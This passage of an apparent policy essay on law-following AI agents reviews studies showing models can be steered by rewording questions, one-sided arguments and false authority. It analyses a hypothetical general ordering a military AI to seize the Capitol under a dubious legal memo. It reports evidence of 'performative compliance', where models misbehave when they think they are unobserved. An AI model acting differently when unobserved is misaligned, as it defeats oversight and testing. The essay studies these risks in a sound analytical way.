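A principal who dislikes an agent's reading can ask again and may get a different one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model each of their 500 questions 20 times, in identical words and with randomness set as low as the settings allowed. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. The more lasting worry is that someone who saw only the answer the principal kept would find nothing wrong with it. When a legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers, none of the legal analysis was unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time.

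The principal can also change the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, with the question in each phrased nine ways. Some versions swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same answer to all nine versions. This result somewhat overstates the problem, because most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and a question like "do you disagree that he is not covered?" confuses people too. GPT-4, the most capable of the models, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in about half of the disputes. A principal would still have many opportunities for what the paper calls "prompt shopping", which means rewording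 a question until the model gives the wanted answer.

### One-sided argument

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested more recent models on 15 appeal cases that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each of 20 model set-ups first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument that GPT-5.1 wrote for the opposite side.

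How often the argument changed a model's decision varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% to 11% of trials, depending on how much reasoning it could do, GPT-5.1 in 17% to 19%, and Qwen3-32B in 81% to 93%. The format of the conversation also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% to 18% of trials when the prompt left out its earlier decision, but in 55% to 66% when the prompt included that decision and presented the argument as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often in the second format.

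Suttle and Lillis point out that some openness to argument is a virtue, because a judge who never changes her mind isn't listening to the arguments. But a judge hears both sides, while an agent working for a grocery firm normally hears only from the firm and not from anyone representing the walkers.

Models also tend to take on a client's point of view without being asked. *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on multi-turn legal consultations, found that models often accept the client's account of the dispute and then use real legal knowledge to support it. The failure is hard to spot because the advice looks professional. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies a similar risk that a model given a role such as defence attorney may leave out relevant facts that hurt its side. A lawyer in court is supposed to do this, but an agent deciding whether it may lawfully act is closer to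 a judge, even though it works for one of the parties.

A principal can add false authority to an argument, and greater capability may not protect a model against it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added more misleading material, and that larger models resisted it less than smaller ones. This seems to conflict with Suttle and Lillis, who found that larger models were generally harder to move with one-sided arguments. One possible explanation is that larger models make better use of whatever sources they receive, so a false source misleads them more. A principal who wanted to steer a model this way would be tempted to use an official legal memo.

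### Good faith and rationalization

O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent to make a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law. The US Supreme Court has twice considered in recent decades whether a reasonable interpretation is enough without good faith.

The law at issue in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) required insurers to notify customers when a credit report led to an "increase" in their premium. Safeco sent no notices to new customers, reasoning that a first premium can't be an increase. The Court rejected this reading but held that Safeco hadn't broken the law recklessly, because the text was unclear, no appeals court had ruled on it, and the reading was not objectively unreasonable. It added that evidence of bad faith would make no difference if the reading was reasonable.

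Defendants in other kinds of cases then tried the same defence. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes, which limited payment to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The pharmacies gave many customers discounts but reported their higher list prices. A lower court ruled for them because their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of the phrase, whether or not they had believed that reading at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the test under the False Claims Act is what a defendant actually believed when it submitted the claim, so a lawyer's later reading can't excuse a company that thought it was cheating.

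The two cases involve different statutes, and *SuperValu* didn't overrule *Safeco*. Both concern punishment for past conduct, whereas an agent is deciding what to do next. But the *SuperValu* rule fits the good-faith standard much better. Under a rule like *Safeco*'s, an agent could decide to use the carts, generate readings until one looked respectable, and satisfy the rule. The same risk complicates the case for borrowing tax law's objective test, which works only if it is demanding enough that a model can't meet it with a clever argument.

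Applying *SuperValu* to an agent requires some substitute for belief, and two checks could provide one without settling whether AI systems have beliefs. One is to make the agent record its reading of the law before it learns what its principal wants, and to require a reason for any later change. The other is for an evaluator to give the agent the same facts about the carts twice, once on behalf of the grocery firm and once on behalf of a walkers' association that wants them gone. If the agent finds the carts lawful when acting for the firm and unlawful when acting for the walkers, its reading depends on the client.

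### Testing a reading against counter-argument

Licato proposes that an AI system should act on the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat, which he calls "minimally defeasible". His example is a charity that wants to hold its annual picnic in the park with motor scooters that make 75.1 decibels. The limit is 75, but the rule allows "reasonable exceptions". One argument for an exception is that police don't usually stop a driver for doing 75.1 miles an hour in a 75 zone. An argument against it is that the exception was meant for rare and urgent needs. Both sides can also appeal to the rule's purpose, one by saying that it protects residents' enjoyment of the park and the other by saying that it limits noise.

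This would be an improvement on letting the agent write a justification for what it is already inclined to do, because it would have to address the arguments that a rationalizing lawyer leaves out. But it is difficult to judge which arguments survive. Suttle and Lillis also ran trials in which each judge model read arguments from both sides, written by different AI advocates assigned to sides at random. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the result changed in 11% to 58% of trials, though in no more than 18% for the large commercial models.

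A reading can therefore win because a more persuasive model argued for it or because of the order in which the readings were presented. A designer could reduce both effects by having the same model argue both sides and running the contest in both orders. If the winner depends on the order, the agent should treat the question as unresolved and account for that doubt when estimating how likely the action is to be illegal.

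### Whether anyone can verify compliance

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that law is an easier target for AI systems than human values. An agent trained to follow the letter of the law may look for the nearest thing the wording doesn't forbid. An agent trained to follow its spirit has to work out the purpose behind each rule, which brings back the moral disagreements that following the law was supposed to avoid.

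The second half of this argument seems too strong. A purposivist agent can look for the park rule's aim in the council's minutes, and it doesn't need a theory of the good life to learn that people complained about fumes. It does need judgment when the minutes show two conflicting aims, so Hernandez Delgado is partly right.

The other objection is "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law while it thinks it is being tested and stops when oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado cites a study of 25 models in which five were more willing to produce harmful output when they believed they were in real use than when they believed they were being evaluated. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal the problem, since a model can leave out the steps that mattered, and this weakens the case for treating that reasoning as evidence of good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues already accept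 that current methods can't reliably produce law-following agents. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated testing, monitoring after release and the power to shut an agent down, and doesn't conclude that the project is hopeless, since legal systems don't assume that people always obey either.

Existing tests mostly cover clear law. Hernandez Delgado describes one in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. An evaluator can score that test because every request is plainly illegal. When a question has no agreed answer, such as whether electric carts are allowed in a park, an evaluator can instead change the client, the wording and the order of the arguments, and count how often the agent's answer changes. This would expose an agent that is easy to steer, but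 not one that recognises the test and gives consistent answers only while it lasts.

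## Who decides what the law requires: a general with a legal memo

An agent can test its own reading of a rule by arguing both sides, but this helps less when its principal produces a legal opinion from the office responsible for answering the question. Davidson (2026) imagines such a case in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought.

General Rennick commands an army corps of uncrewed vehicles, drones and robots through a coordinating AI, so he needs no human soldiers to carry out his orders. He tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters. In a second version, Rennick backs his order to secure the Capitol with a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office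 whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. OLC concludes that the Insurrection Act allows the deployment. The AI can verify that the memo is genuine, but it finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It doesn't know that the new head of OLC is an associate of Rennick's.

If the AI obeys, it may be helping with a coup that the Supreme Court would rule illegal. If it refuses, it puts its own legal judgment above that of a legitimate human authority. Davidson describes both risks and deliberately offers no solution.

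### What the memo leaves out

The AI can settle part of the question by checking who has the power to order a deployment. The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops inside the United States, for example to put down a rebellion. Neither a general nor OLC can invoke it. A president who does must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, and the AI can easily look that up. Rennick's memo shows that OLC thinks a deployment would be lawful, but not that the president has ordered one. Rennick's claim that the government is compromised makes this lack of evidence look worse, because the president heads that government.

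So the AI can decline to act until it has confirmed the president's order, without having to dispute OLC's legal reasoning. A careful human staff officer would probably do the same.

The case is harder if the president has invoked the Act. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president's judgment that an emergency existed as conclusive. An agent that predicts what courts would decide might therefore approve almost any deployment the president ordered, however thin the facts. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that a court can't decide whether to defer without engaging with the statute's history. In a later article, *Eliminating the Insurrection Act’s Broadest Triggers and Deference*, Braver (2026) urges Congress to end the deference altogether. Until courts or Congress change that deference, the prediction approach gives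 little protection against a president who misuses the Act.

### Deferring and refusing

The best argument for deferring to OLC is that its lawyers answer to elected officials and an AI doesn't. They may also know facts the AI can't see. If agents throughout the government each followed their own reading, the executive branch would have no single legal position. If they were all copies of one model, a single misreading could stop every unit at once. Since a clever argument or a reworded question can change a model's reading, an enemy could try to talk the corps out of defending the Capitol.

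However, absolute deference makes a small office the only legal obstacle to a coup. Rennick needed only one friend in the right job, while in an ordinary army he would also have needed thousands of soldiers to go along with him, and some would have refused. Verifying who sent the memo doesn't help, because its author may have been dishonest.

| Design | If the memo is honest | If the memo is corrupt |
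|---|---|---|
| Obey any verified OLC memo | Troops arrive in time | The AI carries out the coup |
| Obey only if its own reading agrees | A lawful deployment fails whenever the AI misreads the law | The AI refuses, unless a better-written memo persuades it |
| Wait until the president confirms the order | Troops arrive late | The coup stalls, unless the president is part of it |

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of memos supporting orders like Rennick's are corrupt, and that the AI objects to 90% of the corrupt ones and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 memos, it would object to 90 corrupt ones and 495 honest ones. Only 90 of those 585 memos, or about 15%, would be corrupt, so the AI would usually be wrong if it concluded from its objection that it was facing a coup.

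An AI agent that sees a 15% chance that the memo is corrupt should still refuse to proceed on the memo alone. If helping a coup is 100 times as bad as failing to carry out a lawful deployment, the agent should proceed only when the chance of corruption is below 1/101, or about 1%. For a routine OLC opinion, such as one on how an agency should calculate leave, wrongly deferring and wrongly refusing might be equally bad. The threshold would then be 50%, and an agent with the same 15% doubt should defer. It seems sensible to let official opinions decide ordinary questions and to demand more before an agent uses force against a legislature.

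Waiting can also do harm. On 6 January 2021 the National Guard reached the Capitol more than three hours after the chief of the Capitol Police asked for help. A designer who chooses the third row of the table needs a fast way to reach the president, and probably someone else to contact if the president can't be reached.

O'Keefe and colleagues quote another possibility from the forecast *AI 2027*, which suggests that military AIs in ambiguous constitutional crises could "simply default to sitting them out" and leave matters to the human military. This works as long as there is a human military, but if the whole army is automated, an AI that sits out a real insurrection lets the insurgents win.

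### Who has to follow an official reading

The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, presidents usually delegate this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). A February 2025 executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), put the principle in unusually strong terms. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" and bars employees from advancing a contrary reading as the position of the United States without permission.

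The order covers fewer people than this suggests. It uses the definition of "employees" in Title 5 of the US Code, which limits the term to people appointed in the civil service and excludes the uniformed services from the civil service. Section 7 therefore doesn't seem to apply to General Rennick, and it doesn't apply to his AI, which hasn't been appointed to the civil service. Soldiers take their orders through the chain of command. Under the rules for courts-martial, a soldier who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at her own risk, because the court may infer that the order was lawful. The court can't infer this about a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

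Official readings of the law also change. Lawfare's *How the Insurrection Act (Properly Understood) Limits Domestic Deployments* describes two statutes that earlier administrations used only to call up the National Guard, relying on other laws to authorise what the Guard then did. The current administration has challenged that understanding in court. Techdirt's *DOJ Issues Memo Saying There's Nothing Illegal About The Military Arresting Migrants* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department approved another domestic role for troops, arresting migrants. An agent built to defer absolutely to official readings would adopt each new one on the day it appeared, whether or not it was sound.

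Congress could pass a law requiring the executive branch to use AI agents that refuse illegal orders, even when the president thinks the orders are legal. In Question 8 of their agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether such a law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for his own branch.

A defender of the law could say that an agent that refuses is only declining to do the work, not issuing a rival interpretation, and that the president can find someone else to do the work. Congress already protects civil servants from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Congress also has express constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces.

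The president's lawyers could reply that this comparison fails once agents do most of the work. The president can ask someone else if one civil servant refuses, but not if every agent does. In practice, the agents would have a veto over his reading of the law. Both this objection and the case for having the statute get stronger as the government automates more. A statute might survive more easily if it let the president override a refusal through named human officials who put the order in writing. That would restore some of the human cooperation that Rennick's corps removed.

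### When official advice excuses a lawbreaker

American courts sometimes excuse a person for breaking the law if an official had told her that the act was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court held that it would be a kind of entrapment to convict people for doing what the state had told them they could do. The Model Penal Code, a template that many state legislatures have used, allows the excuse when someone reasonably relies on an official statement of the law, such as a court decision or an official interpretation from the body responsible for that law.

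A related defence excuses a soldier who followed an unlawful order, unless she knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. OLC has tried to offer soldiers more certainty. According to Briefly's *The DOJ's Cartels Memo Is Legal Quicksand*, an OLC memo on attacks against Venezuelan cartels assured service members that they could rely on its conclusions and would be immune from prosecution.

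None of this gives Rennick's AI a good reason to obey. The excuse protects people from punishment for something they have already done, but it doesn't make the act lawful. It also requires that they actually relied on the advice, and an AI that has read the memo and found it unsound isn't relying on it. Similarly, a pharmacy that thought it was overcharging couldn't defend itself with a reasonable reading of the law that it never held. The excuse also wouldn't help Rennick if he had arranged for his associate to write the memo.

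The law is lenient with soldiers partly because nobody expects a private to check OLC's legal analysis in the middle of an operation. An AI can read the statute, the memo and the main cases in a few minutes, so it needs that leniency much less.

### One judge and every agent

Agents could follow judges instead of OLC, but then a plotter would want to capture a judge. Controlling even one district judge would give the plotter great power if that judge's ruling could change the law for every agent at once, the danger that O'Keefe and colleagues raise in Question 9. They expect the pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work.

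Some of this problem depends on the agent's design. A district court's decision doesn't bind other judges, even in the same district, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court sharply limited orders that protect people who aren't parties to the case. An agent that treated each new district ruling as settled law would give the judge more power than the legal system does. If the agent instead tried to predict what higher courts would decide, it would count the ruling as one piece of evidence.

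As a remedy, the article proposes a randomly drawn panel of district judges. This has a precedent in certain election cases, which Congress sends to three-judge panels because those cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

Suppose 10% of district judges hold an eccentric view. A challenger who can choose where to sue only has to find one of them. If the court system assigns one judge at random, the chance of an eccentric ruling is 10%. With three random judges deciding by majority, it falls to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Random assignment also makes corruption harder, since a plotter can't know in advance which judges to bribe.

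A panel doesn't help when most judges share the mistake. If 60% of them do, the chance that the panel gets it wrong is about 65%, slightly higher than with a single judge. Assembling a panel also takes time, and Rennick wants the Capitol tonight. The proposal would need judges on call, as courts already have for urgent warrants, and a rule for what agents do while they wait.

### Whether courts can settle the question in time

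One of the main arguments for aligning AI to law instead of ethics is that law has established procedures for authoritatively resolving disagreements about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that ethics has nothing like them. They cite an AI safety textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who adds that human decision-makers have to stay part of the process. In his view, law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique."

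The comparison with ethics is fair, but courts usually rule after someone has acted, and some questions about executive power never reach them. In 2002 OLC advised that interrogators could lawfully use very harsh methods on detainees. Interrogators used the methods, and OLC withdrew its main memo in 2004, before any court had ruled on it.

Courts can act quickly when somebody has grounds to sue. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. *A New Low?* (Shaub, 2026) describes a recent OLC opinion that made an extraordinary constitutional claim about presidential records. Several organisations sued in April, shortly after the opinion came out, and a judge scheduled argument for mid-May. But a coup could be over in a day, before a court moving at that speed had heard argument.

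Truman could give the mills back, but if Rennick's corps takes the Capitol, there may be no Congress left to object, and a court that rules against Rennick would need someone to enforce its order. The Lawfare proceedings list immunity and possible pardons among the reasons that suing officials afterwards is a weak remedy in any case, and note that an AI agent does not fear prison.

The argument from settlement procedures therefore works for disputes that can wait, and it gives an agent a reason to postpone them where it can. Judges do something similar when they issue a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until the court decides the case. Applied to Rennick, the argument favours leaving the corps in its barracks until someone with authority answers the question.

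### Developers decide by default

Somebody still has to train the AI to do this. Unless legislatures choose how an agent treats an official opinion, its developer does.

OpenAI publishes its choices in a document called the Model Spec. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, quotes a rule from an early version that required the model to "comply with applicable laws" and not to engage in illegal activity. That covers murder and fraud, but it doesn't help when a general and an AI disagree about what is illegal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a reasonable goal for a company but a poor basis for law-following in government, where immunity can mean that an illegal act carries little penalty.

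OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Rennick's order puts those two aims in conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

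Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on legitimacy than on legality. Under it, Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, the power is accountable and the action is open rather than concealed. A model that followed this would probably refuse Rennick without interpreting the Insurrection Act. But it would be relying on its own moral judgment, which O'Keefe and colleagues hoped law could mostly replace. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

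Customers can challenge a developer's choices, as the US Department of War did in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the new terms in February, and in March the department declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

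The dispute is still in court. In August, a federal judge in California found unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, about three weeks after the 180 days would have run out. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked that court to reconsider. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that judges in such cases should separate genuine security judgments from pretexts. Rennick's AI would have to do the same with the memo.

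The phrase "any lawful use" leaves open who decides which uses are lawful. The department would presumably decide first, on the advice of its own lawyers, who have to follow OLC. A new OLC opinion could then expand what the military may do with a model without any change to the contract. If the contract explicitly banned mass surveillance, the ban would still apply after OLC had declared the surveillance legal.
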